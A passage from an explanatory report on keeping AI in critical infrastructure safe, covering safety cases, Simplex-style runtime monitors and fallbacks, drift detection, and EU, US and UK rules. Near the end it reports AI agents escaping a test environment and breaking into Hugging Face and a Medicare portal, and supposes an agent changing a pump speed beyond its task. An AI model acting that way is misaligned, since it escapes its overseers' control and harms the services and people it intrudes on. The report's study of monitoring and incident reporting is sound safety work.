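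The same dispute has reached the developers of the most capable AI models. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases make developers reason worse, and would rather they concentrated on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end to justify a release. The reply is fair, but a company under pressure to launch will be tempted to write that kind of case.

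Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to build doubt into the method with defeaters and with counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related idea, the risk case, and note that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined and rejected it. They add that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, not to accompany it. Neither side offers a test of which approach finds more faults. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same safety case with planted errors, having some review it in the usual way and others argue against it, and counting the errors each team finds.

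Until someone has done this, a counter-case is probably worth paying for when a system can black out a region, because a few weeks of work by an independent team cost little compared with a single power cut. The grid company could give the team access to the simulator and let it add doubts that can be closed only by new evidence or by a named executive accepting the risk. Reviewers should then look at the response to each doubt. If every response rewords a claim and none reports a new test, the reviewers have good reason to send the case back.

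## How a deployed system is kept within safe limits

A storm, a sensor fault or a software change will eventually put an AI system in conditions it wasn't tested for, however carefully the company tested it. Operators therefore need equipment that limits what the system can do while it runs, and a way to notice when old test results no longer apply.

### A capable controller with a simple backup

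Runtime assurance means checking a system's behaviour during operation and overriding it before it becomes unsafe. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the process, although nobody has proved it safe. A simpler controller that engineers can verify is the fallback. A runtime monitor watches the process and the high-performance controller's proposed actions, and switches to the fallback if those actions could lead to an unsafe state.

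*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for large models, including multimodal ones. The model can be as capable as its developers can make it, but it controls equipment only while the monitor's checks pass. The monitor can also use what the paper calls shielding, where it blocks or changes a single action and leaves the model in charge. The fixed dose range in the water plant's controller is a simple shield. The paper is a research agenda, and most of the practical experience comes from systems without such models.

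Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have done the same if an autopilot had failed, because it needs only the aircraft's state and the terrain ahead.

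This independence makes the design attractive for AI because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the backup again every time the main controller changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with runtime assurance. A model that triggers the backup every hour is of little use, even if the system stays safe.

### The last moment to switch

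Suppose the water plant has a storage tank that must not pass 100 cm. A multimodal model decides when to fill it, using electricity prices, rainfall forecasts and camera images of the river intake. The water rises at most 2 cm a minute, and detecting a problem and switching to the fallback, which closes the inlet, takes 4 minutes. The monitor must act by the level

h = H − r × d = 100 − 2 × 4 = 92 cm

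where H is the limit, r the fastest possible rise and d the delay. At 95 cm the tank hasn't overflowed, but if the water is rising at full speed and the switch has only just begun, it will reach 103 cm. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no brake can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the system within the states from which the fallback can still recover, a smaller set than the permitted states.

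Slower detection shrinks this set. Suppose the tank's level must also stay above 50 cm, so that the pumps don't run dry, and that it falls at most 3 cm a minute. The fallback can stop the level from falling as well as rising.

| Detection plus switching | Switch by, when the level is rising | Switch by, when it is falling | Range left for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98 cm | 53 cm | 45 cm |
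| 4 minutes | 92 cm | 62 cm | 30 cm |
| 8 minutes | 84 cm | 74 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 minutes | 80 cm | 80 cm | None |

With a ten-minute delay, no level is safe for the AI, however good the model is, so a faster valve could help the plant more than a better model.

The 4 minutes might consist of one minute between sensor reports, two minutes waiting for two more readings in case the first was a glitch, and one minute for the valve to close. Dropping the extra readings would move the switching point to 96 cm but cause more false alarms. The developers of Auto GCAS took false alarms seriously because one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. They measured how late pilots chose to pull up, and aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and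 to prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because the system cannot prevent collisions if pilots have turned it off.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in a Simplex design. For the tank, a single threshold of 92 cm is enough, but it depends on assumptions about the sensor and the inflow. If the sensor can read 1 cm too low, the monitor has to act at a reading of 91 cm. If someone installs a second inlet pump and the water can rise 3 cm a minute, the water can reach 104 cm after a switch at 92 cm.

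A power grid or a moving car has no such simple boundary, so the monitor can repeatedly simulate what would happen if the fallback took over now, and switch to it before the predicted outcome becomes unacceptable. Hobbs and colleagues note that these forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Engineers may also lack a fallback they can prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

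The plant also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI regains control at 91.9 cm, it may open the inlet again, and the valve will open and close repeatedly until it wears out. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup keeps control forever. A compromise is to return control only after the level has dropped below 80 cm and an operator has looked at what went wrong.

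Some dangers are hard to monitor. Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant state, and that some properties depend on hidden conditions or future events. Water level is easy to measure, but bacteria in the water are harder to monitor because a laboratory culture can take a day. No meter can measure whether a model has described a photograph correctly.

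Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the extra parts cost money, can fail and give attackers more targets. If two float switches can run the tank nearly as cheaply as the model, the plant should use them.

### The 2025 guidance for operational technology

Cybersecurity agencies also tell operators to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they choose AI. This advice comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance that sorts AI uses by Purdue level. Nine agencies from seven countries issued the guidance on 3 December 2025, and following it is voluntary.

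The agencies recommend that a plant push data out to an AI system, ideally through one-way transfers and audited buffers, so that the model receives readings but has no path back to the equipment. Plants commonly give the AI system a standing connection into their network to fetch readings, but anyone who takes over the system can then use that connection too. Pushing data out suits a model that advises or supervises. A model that controls equipment needs a way to send commands, so the plant would have to run it inside the OT network or open a narrow channel that accepts only, say, a pump speed within a fixed range.

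The agencies also want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest adding points where a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds, a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state.

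Operators should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below the required level of performance or safety. The plant's procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance gives no numbers, and the same numbers are unlikely to suit dams, hospitals and railways, so a plant that adopts it still has to work out its own thresholds.

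The agencies are blunter about language models, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Their definition of an LLM includes models that learn from multimodal data, so the judgement covers most vision-language models. It doesn't rule out using a language model to summarise the maintenance log, but a summary that leaves out a warning can still influence a safety decision.

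### Four levels of autonomy

There are options between full control and none. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of human oversight and match them to tasks. The water-plant examples below are illustrations.

| Mode | The person's role | Suggested use | Example in a water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Stabilising equipment faster than people can | A small model evens out pump pressure every second within fixed limits |
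| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | The model fills the tank while an operator watches |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Restoring service, high-consequence decisions | An operator approves reopening a burst main |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery | Managers decide which districts keep their water in a flood |

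Under one proposal, human approval would be the default in health care. Supervision would be the default for routine robot inspections of pipes and tunnels, with approval required if the result could affect safety or interrupt service. The same system may move between these modes of oversight as conditions change.

CISA's guidance is stricter about the second row. Sharma and Pursiainen would let a model run a stable process under supervision, while the agencies doubt that a supervisor will notice trouble in time. The tank's automatic monitor answers most of that objection because it acts at 92 cm whether or not the operator is watching. Requiring approval for every action can also overload the operator. If the model adjusts each of 20 tanks every five minutes, an operator gets 240 requests an hour, one every 15 seconds, and will soon approve them without looking.

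The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments and no thresholds for changing modes. Its hardest step is moving towards more human control in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement then, and recommend investing in exercises and simulation-based training. Tying the change of mode to the operating envelope would also help. If the river becomes cloudier than in any of the tests, the software could automatically require approval, so that nobody has to recognise the crisis first.

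### Where fallback breaks

If the tank's monitor reads the same level sensor as the model, a faulty sensor can mislead both. If the sensor sticks at 80 cm, both will receive a reading of 80 cm while the tank overflows. A mechanical float switch at 92 cm, wired directly to the valve, works differently and would probably not fail at the same moment. The monitor can also check whether readings are plausible, since a level that stays exactly the same for ten minutes with the inlet open is suspicious. Hobbs and colleagues describe a worse possibility for Auto GCAS, which could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation system failed. The designers therefore made it inactive when a system it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection during those failures.

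A multimodal model can create this problem in a less obvious way. In many designs, the model turns camera images into a list of objects, and the monitor checks that list. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the car can still hit someone even if every later check is correct.

Stopping can be dangerous. A car can pull over, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle at a safe height. If the tank's fallback only closes the inlet at 92 cm and customers draw 3 cm a minute, the level reaches the lower limit after 14 minutes. A better fallback keeps the water flowing with a crude rule, such as opening the inlet at 70 cm and closing it at 85 cm. This rule costs more to run because it doesn't use electricity prices or forecasts, but it can work all night.

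A fallback that is safe for one unit may be harmful when thousands use it at once, as happened when stopped robotaxis overloaded Waymo's remote staff. Suppose an AI service limits 10,000 car chargers to 2 kW each during the evening peak, and each charger returns to its normal 7 kW when it loses contact. An outage at the service then adds 50 MW to the grid within seconds, a surge that a test of a single charger would not reveal. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to 30 minutes before returning to 7 kW, the load rises by less than 2 MW a minute and the grid operator has time to respond.

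Manual operation may also no longer be possible, because staff have lost the skill or because there are too few of them. A plant with 40 valves that each need a ten-minute adjustment every hour needs seven people to operate them manually. If it has cut its night shift to two, they can't do it, however well trained they are. The plant then needs simpler automation as its fallback, and has to keep the old controllers, their spare parts and someone who can repair them.

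### Detecting drift

Even with a good fallback, operators should monitor the model for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. CISA's guidance names changes to the production process as one cause, and a new treatment chemical or a replaced camera could have this effect. The agencies advise operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to record its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them apart from human actions.

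| What to record | A change worth checking | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More dark or blank photographs | Dirty lens, new camera, winter light |
| Outputs | "Normal" rises from 97% to 99.9% of answers | The model has stopped using the photograph |
| Fallbacks | Five a week instead of one | A worse model or a failing sensor |
| Outcomes | Readings taken by hand disagree with the model more often | Any of the above |

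Only the last row measures errors directly, and it takes work. Suppose the model misreads 2% of gauge photographs, and each week a technician checks 200 of them at the gauge. About four errors are normal. A common rule in statistical process control, which the agencies also suggest for monitoring AI outputs, is to raise an alarm when a count exceeds its average by three standard deviations. With n photographs and an error rate p, that limit is

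np + 3√(np(1 − p)) = 4 + 3 × 1.98 ≈ 9.9

Ten errors in a week set off the alarm, which would happen by chance only about once in two and a half years at the usual 2% error rate. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has only a 28% chance of going off in any week, so the plant will need three or four weeks on average to notice. Checking 800 photographs a week would give the plant about an 80% chance of catching the change in the first week. Until the change is detected, either the model must be harmless at twice its usual error rate or the fallback must prevent the harm.

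Plant staff should also keep a fixed set of old photographs with known readings and run the model on it every day. If the score on the fixed set drops, the model or its software has changed. If that score holds steady while errors on new photographs increase, the plant has changed. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so staff first have to measure how much the score varies from day to day when nothing has changed.

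### When to renew the evidence

Some changes don't require a new safety case. Zheng and colleagues propose linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a change affects only the claims that depend on what changed. For example, a shift in conditions can invalidate the tests used to set a monitor's threshold, even if it doesn't make the system unsafe.

If the plant installs a new model to fill the tank, the 92 cm limit still holds because its calculation doesn't depend on the model. The plant does have to retest how well the model schedules filling and check how operators react to it. If the plant instead adds a second inlet pump, the limit drops to 88 cm (100 − 3 × 4), even though the AI is unchanged. A change-control process that tracks only software versions would not detect this change.

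Retraining needs similar care. In the neural design by Phan and colleagues, the controller can learn from the mistakes that trigger the backup. The backup still protects the system during retraining, but every round produces an untested model. In its guidance, CISA tells operators to keep refining models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. For a plant, this probably means collecting the mistakes, retraining offline and releasing a new version a few times a year.

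Before a release, the plant can run the new version beside the old one without acting on its output, then use it on one treatment line for a week. A faulty update from a supplier can affect every customer at once, but a plant that installs updates line by line loses only one line. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, has to restore the model together with its instructions, document collection, thresholds and software libraries, because an old model with new instructions is another untested combination. The plant should practise rollback and time it. If it takes six hours, the fallback has to run the process safely for at least that long.

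### Approving updates in advance

Where a regulator has to approve a system, every update can mean a new application, and a manufacturer may put off a useful correction to avoid the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application, and the manufacturer can then make each described change without a new one.

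Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest scans from two brands of scanner. In its plan, the company could state that it will add a third brand, test the new version on 1,000 scans from hospitals whose data it didn't use in training, and release that version only if it finds at least as many collapsed lungs as before on all three brands. If the new version fails the test, the old one stays in use. Changing the software from advising radiologists to issuing diagnoses without them would be far outside this plan.

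According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's draft guidance for medical devices in general asks that the plan include "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify and validate. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that changes outside the plan can still require a new submission.

The approach would also suit a water company or a grid operator, because it forces everyone to agree on the test before anyone knows the result. Its protection depends on the quality of that test and on the manufacturer knowing what it will change. A company whose product calls a general-purpose model on someone else's servers can't describe next year's version of that model, so it would have to use a fixed version or host the model itself.

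### When a provider changes a hosted model

An operator that rents a model has less control over it than one that owns it, because the provider may replace the model, add a filter or send some requests to a different model, as Anthropic did when Claude Fable 5 returned to service.

Much of the operator's protection has to be in the contract. CISA's guidance advises operators to ask vendors for explicit details of AI features, notice when the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and a way for the operator to disable AI features. For a hosted model, an operator should also ask for a dated version that won't change, advance notice of its withdrawal, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. Without that overlap, a plant that gets 14 days' notice and needs 35 days of tests has to run on its fallback for 21 days.

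The provider's notices won't cover changes it considers minor, so the daily test on a fixed set of photographs is more important here than for a model the plant owns. The operator should keep the provider from training on these photographs. Otherwise, the score could stay high while the model gets worse on new ones. A few hundred photographs can still miss rare errors. When the score drops, the software should switch to the fallback before anyone phones the provider.

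The agencies also suggest asking whether a product can run on site or without a constant internet connection. A model on the plant's own computers changes only when the plant changes it, and it keeps working when the provider has an outage. But the plant has to buy the hardware, install security fixes and find staff who understand the model. Models that small companies can run themselves may also be weaker. An operator that can't host a model or get a version that won't change should use a rented model only for tasks it could suspend for several weeks, such as drafting maintenance reports.

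## Who approves, inspects and investigates infrastructure AI

A contract gives an operator only the rights its supplier agrees to. A small water company would struggle to make a large AI developer hand over test results or postpone an update, but a regulator may have the legal power to do so. Regulators can use such powers before a system goes into service, while it runs or after it has caused harm, and they can also use them on the companies that supply it. The EU has the most detailed binding rules for AI in infrastructure. The United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance and sector regulators, and Britain is still working out how to measure the problem.

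### What the EU counts as high-risk

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's preamble is a system that monitors water pressure. Components that serve only cybersecurity don't count.

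The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only improves efficiency, convenience or quality control doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

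Under this definition, the water plant's dosing model is probably high-risk even if its supplier sells it as a way to save chemicals, because a wrong dose can make people ill. The model that fills the storage tank is harder to classify, because the definition doesn't specify whether to judge it with or without its safeguards. A failure could flood the plant, but with a working monitor and a float switch, the failure would only waste electricity. Under the preamble, the provider also determines a system's intended purpose, which gives suppliers some room to argue for the lighter category.

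The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which AI systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into modules and must assess a group of cooperating AI agents as a whole.

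An exception also covers systems that belong to a listed area but don't materially influence decisions. A tool that puts maintenance logs in date order might qualify, while an assistant that recommends switching steps to a grid operator almost certainly would not. Gowling WLG describes the exception as narrow. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. If it does, the provider writes down its reasons before putting the system on the market and registers the system. National authorities can ask to see the reasons.

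### Who checks a system before Europeans use it

The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, has most of the duties. It must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee the system. It must also show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears dangerous. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

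These duties overlap a good deal with the contents of a safety case, but the provider of a utility's AI checks its own documentation and declares that the system conforms, without any required independent review. Among the uses the Act lists by name, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, as the European Union states in the 2026 amendments. The Act may therefore require an outside assessor for a face-recognition system but not for a model that doses the water of a million people.

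AI in other infrastructure often falls under product-safety law, which has its own checks and dates.

| AI system | Who checks it before use | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing model in a waterworks | Its provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that reads medical scans | An outside body, where medical-device law requires one | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in a machine | Whoever machinery law requires | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
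| Driverless car | The vehicle approval authority | Once vehicle law includes equivalent duties |

A supplier that adapts one multimodal model for all four uses must produce evidence for four different procedures, and no single authority receives all of it.

### The delay to 2 December 2027

The duties for utilities were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their authorities in time. This is a reasonable argument for a delay, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a provider can't know what an authority will accept without a standard. But utilities are buying AI systems in the meantime, and some of these may never have to meet the duties.

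A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. A waterworks could therefore buy such a system in 2030. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design.

This could discourage improvements. If a supplier discovers in 2029 that its dosing model misreads very muddy water, retraining the model might count as a significant change and trigger every high-risk duty at once. The supplier therefore has a financial reason to leave the error uncorrected. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work better because a manufacturer can agree in advance on how to test such a correction.

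Existing law still applies during the delay. A waterworks that sends out contaminated water breaks drinking-water rules whether a person or a model chose the chemical dose. These rules limit the harm, but they don't require anyone to examine the model before harm occurs.

### Approval in the United States and Britain

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so approval depends on the sector. The FDA reviews AI in medical devices before hospitals can use it. For the grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability standards, which become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. For example, a grid company must plan for the loss of a major line. This requirement applies whether an engineer or an AI assistant recommends the switching, but nobody has to approve the assistant.

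Oversight is weaker for water. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect public water systems, but it withdrew the instruction later that year after several states and two water associations challenged it in court. Because the EPA struggled to require even basic security checks, it is unlikely to start testing AI models used for chemical dosing without a new law.

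The federal government's main project is the NIST profile announced in April 2026. Sheh and Stanley write that it will guide operators to suitable risk-management practices and help them state their needs in terms suppliers can act on. One of their examples is a robot or vehicle that combines multimodal sensing with redundant safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, which always gives the same output for the same input. Another is a plant monitor that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it.

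The profile will be voluntary, and operators can't use it yet. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists the concept note as the latest step and says that NIST is also revising the framework the profile will build on. NIST has published a preliminary draft of a separate profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Those three areas don't include sensor faults such as a dirty camera lens.

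States can give NIST's voluntary documents some legal force. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing, but it also requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by an AI system to write a risk-management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a similar standard. Operators can write the policy after deploying the system, so the law doesn't require approval before use.

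California's SB 833, a bill from the same year, was stricter. It proposed that state agencies running critical infrastructure have a person monitor the AI in real time and approve its actions before they take effect. This would work for an assistant that makes a few recommendations a day, but a model that adjusts 20 tanks every five minutes would send the person more requests than they could review. Because the bill focuses on state agencies, it also leaves out private utilities and most city waterworks.

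Britain, too, leaves AI in infrastructure largely to existing regulators, such as Ofgem for energy and the Drinking Water Inspectorate for water in England and Wales. They apply existing duties to whatever technology a company uses, and no general law requires them to approve an AI system before it is used.

### Inspection while a system runs

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep monitoring how it performs after the sale. The Commission must publish guidance on plans for this monitoring by 2 September 2027, with a template that providers may use. National authorities can demand documents and order a company to correct or withdraw a system.

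Which authority supervises a system depends on who built it. If an AI developer sold a grid assistant based on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, would normally supervise the assistant. If a grid software company built the assistant by adapting that model, a national authority would supervise it instead. The EU also leaves some cases to national authorities where a sector has its own supervisor. Providers register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities rather than in the EU's database, so finding every waterworks in the EU that uses a given model could take 27 enquiries, one to each member state.

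Each American agency responsible for protecting a critical sector had to submit a first assessment of that sector's AI risks by January 2024. All of them did, but *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that none of the assessments was complete. The government had not instructed the agencies to fully measure how likely an attack was or how much harm it could do. Without those two estimates, an agency has no good way to choose what to inspect first.

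RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a monitoring framework that the research institute is developing with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project focuses on energy and water, and also covers food and telecommunications. It draws on interviews, surveys and workshops with operators and regulators, and has not yet reported results.

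The framework will separate how much an organisation uses AI, what could make that use fragile, and how mature its safeguards are. Suppose one water company uses AI in 40 processes and regularly practises running each of them without it. Another uses AI in only two, but rents both models from the same supplier and has no staff left who can do the work by hand. A survey that counted AI systems would rank the first company as the greater risk, although the second is in more danger from an outage. The sources of fragility RAND Europe lists include dependence on a few vendors, loss of skills and failures that spread between connected systems.

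The indicators will be only as accurate as the answers operators give, and a questionnaire sent to head office could miss the kind of unsanctioned chatbot use that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found in Australia. The AI Security Institute is also a research body, so it can't order a company to give it access to a control room.

### Outside auditors

A regulator without enough AI specialists could require companies to hire independent auditors. The US government recommends something similar to AI developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises them to work with external auditors and evaluators. The auditors would assess how well a company controls and monitors its AI agents and detects incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("Super intelligence",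 or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, with factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

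A water regulator could copy the arrangement used to audit factory smoke, although the safety of an AI system is harder to measure. Each plant would pay into a fund, and the regulator would send an auditor with difficult photographs that the supplier had never seen. The auditor would also need the plant's logs and permission to test the fallback. An audit of the AI developer alone would not show whether the plant's camera is dirty or whether anyone on the night shift can run the pumps.

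### Which failures someone has to report

Under the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions. If AI caused a blackout like the Iberian one of 2025, which ended within a day, a company could argue that it was reversible and did not have to be reported on that ground. Deaths and serious injuries would still require a report. Since the delay covers the article that defines high-risk systems, the reporting duty will have little practical effect on utilities before December 2027.

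EU operators already report serious failures under other laws. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive, for instance, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But these reports do not have to identify any AI model involved, so if a model stops a pump, investigators may not be able to connect the incident with a similar failure elsewhere.

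The American practices of October 2026 introduce the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that an AI agent takes without being told to and that breach the operator's controls or the limits of the agent's task. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised use of physical equipment as one example. They distinguish these incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. Three hypothetical events at the water plant show what each term covers.

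| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a manual, and the AI agent follows it and changes the dose | Yes | No, because the attacker directed the action |
| An agent with the task of writing a report changes a pump's speed by itself | Probably | Yes |
| A dirty lens leads the dosing model to choose too low a dose | No | No |

The last event is the most ordinary and could make the most people ill, but neither definition covers it because the model stays within its task and nobody breaks into anything. NIST has noticed this gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. These plans grew out of a May 2026 workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists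 clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

The practices ask companies to tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public about incidents. They also cover near-misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Sharing information about control incidents is voluntary, though existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents still apply.

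A reporting deadline doesn't help much if the company is slow to notice the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They carried out 17,600 actions over about four and a half days and got into accounts on four other services, according to a column in SC Media. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A two-day deadline starting then would have given OpenAI until 22 July to report, six days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

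Notification was also delayed in 2026 after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. A water company could face the same delay if its supplier learned of a fault first, although neither case involved AI built into infrastructure.

### Powers over suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising the technology companies that other businesses depend on. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, European regulators identify critical technology providers by how many financial companies rely on them, for which functions, and how hard they would be to replace. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

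One of three European authorities then oversees each provider. It can demand information, inspect the provider's premises and recommend changes. A provider that withholds information can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. The provider doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but it must explain any refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service.

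In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system. The Bank of England and two financial regulators can then make rules for those suppliers, require incident reports and tests, and give them binding directions. They can also restrict a supplier that breaks the rules.

Both schemes exist to protect finance. A waterworks that rents the same servers as a bank also benefits if financial regulators make those servers more reliable, but the regulators have no reason to check whether a fix for banks leaves the waterworks' control room without its AI assistant. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed powers to designate critical suppliers in other sectors, including energy, water and health. The bill deals with the security of networks and computer systems, so it wouldn't by itself require anyone to test whether a model's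 outputs are sound.

The AI Act gives the AI Office power over the developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it. Under the 2026 amendments, a supplier whose customer turns its AI system into a high-risk one must give that customer documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not use its system that way, as suppliers of office chatbots probably will. A waterworks that adapted such a chatbot for dosing would then take on the provider's duties without the supplier's help. If a company builds a high-risk product on someone else's model, however, the two must agree in writing on the information and access the company will get.

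### The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026, *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on the president to add AI as a seventeenth. The new sector would include model developers, data centres, chip makers and the services that deliver AI to customers.

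CISA has proposed four criteria for a new critical infrastructure sector: its members perform a common function, a disruption would do severe national harm, existing rules don't manage the risk adequately, and government coordination would bring a real benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets these criteria because many other sectors build on models from a few developers, so a weakness in one model can spread widely. Its report shows that governments, banks and energy companies use AI. This is weaker evidence that a disruption would do severe national harm, because wide use doesn't prove that services would stop without AI.

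Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, such as threat intelligence and support after an attack. It would also give the sector a lead agency, for which the report recommends CISA. Stephanie Justice of the same group says in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* that voluntary measures by companies are not enough. But designation wouldn't create binding safety rules, so the report also recommends that Congress let the executive branch set minimum security standards.

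Two former officials raise practical objections in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, expects agencies to fight over who leads, as they did over a proposed space sector. He points out that ANCHOR-CI, a programme from July 2026, already lets CISA call companies together quickly and add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre, expects AI developers to be designated eventually but warns that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function. Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, which sells data-recovery products, supports designation in his SC Media column but doesn't want it to become a "regulatory hammer" that slows adoption.

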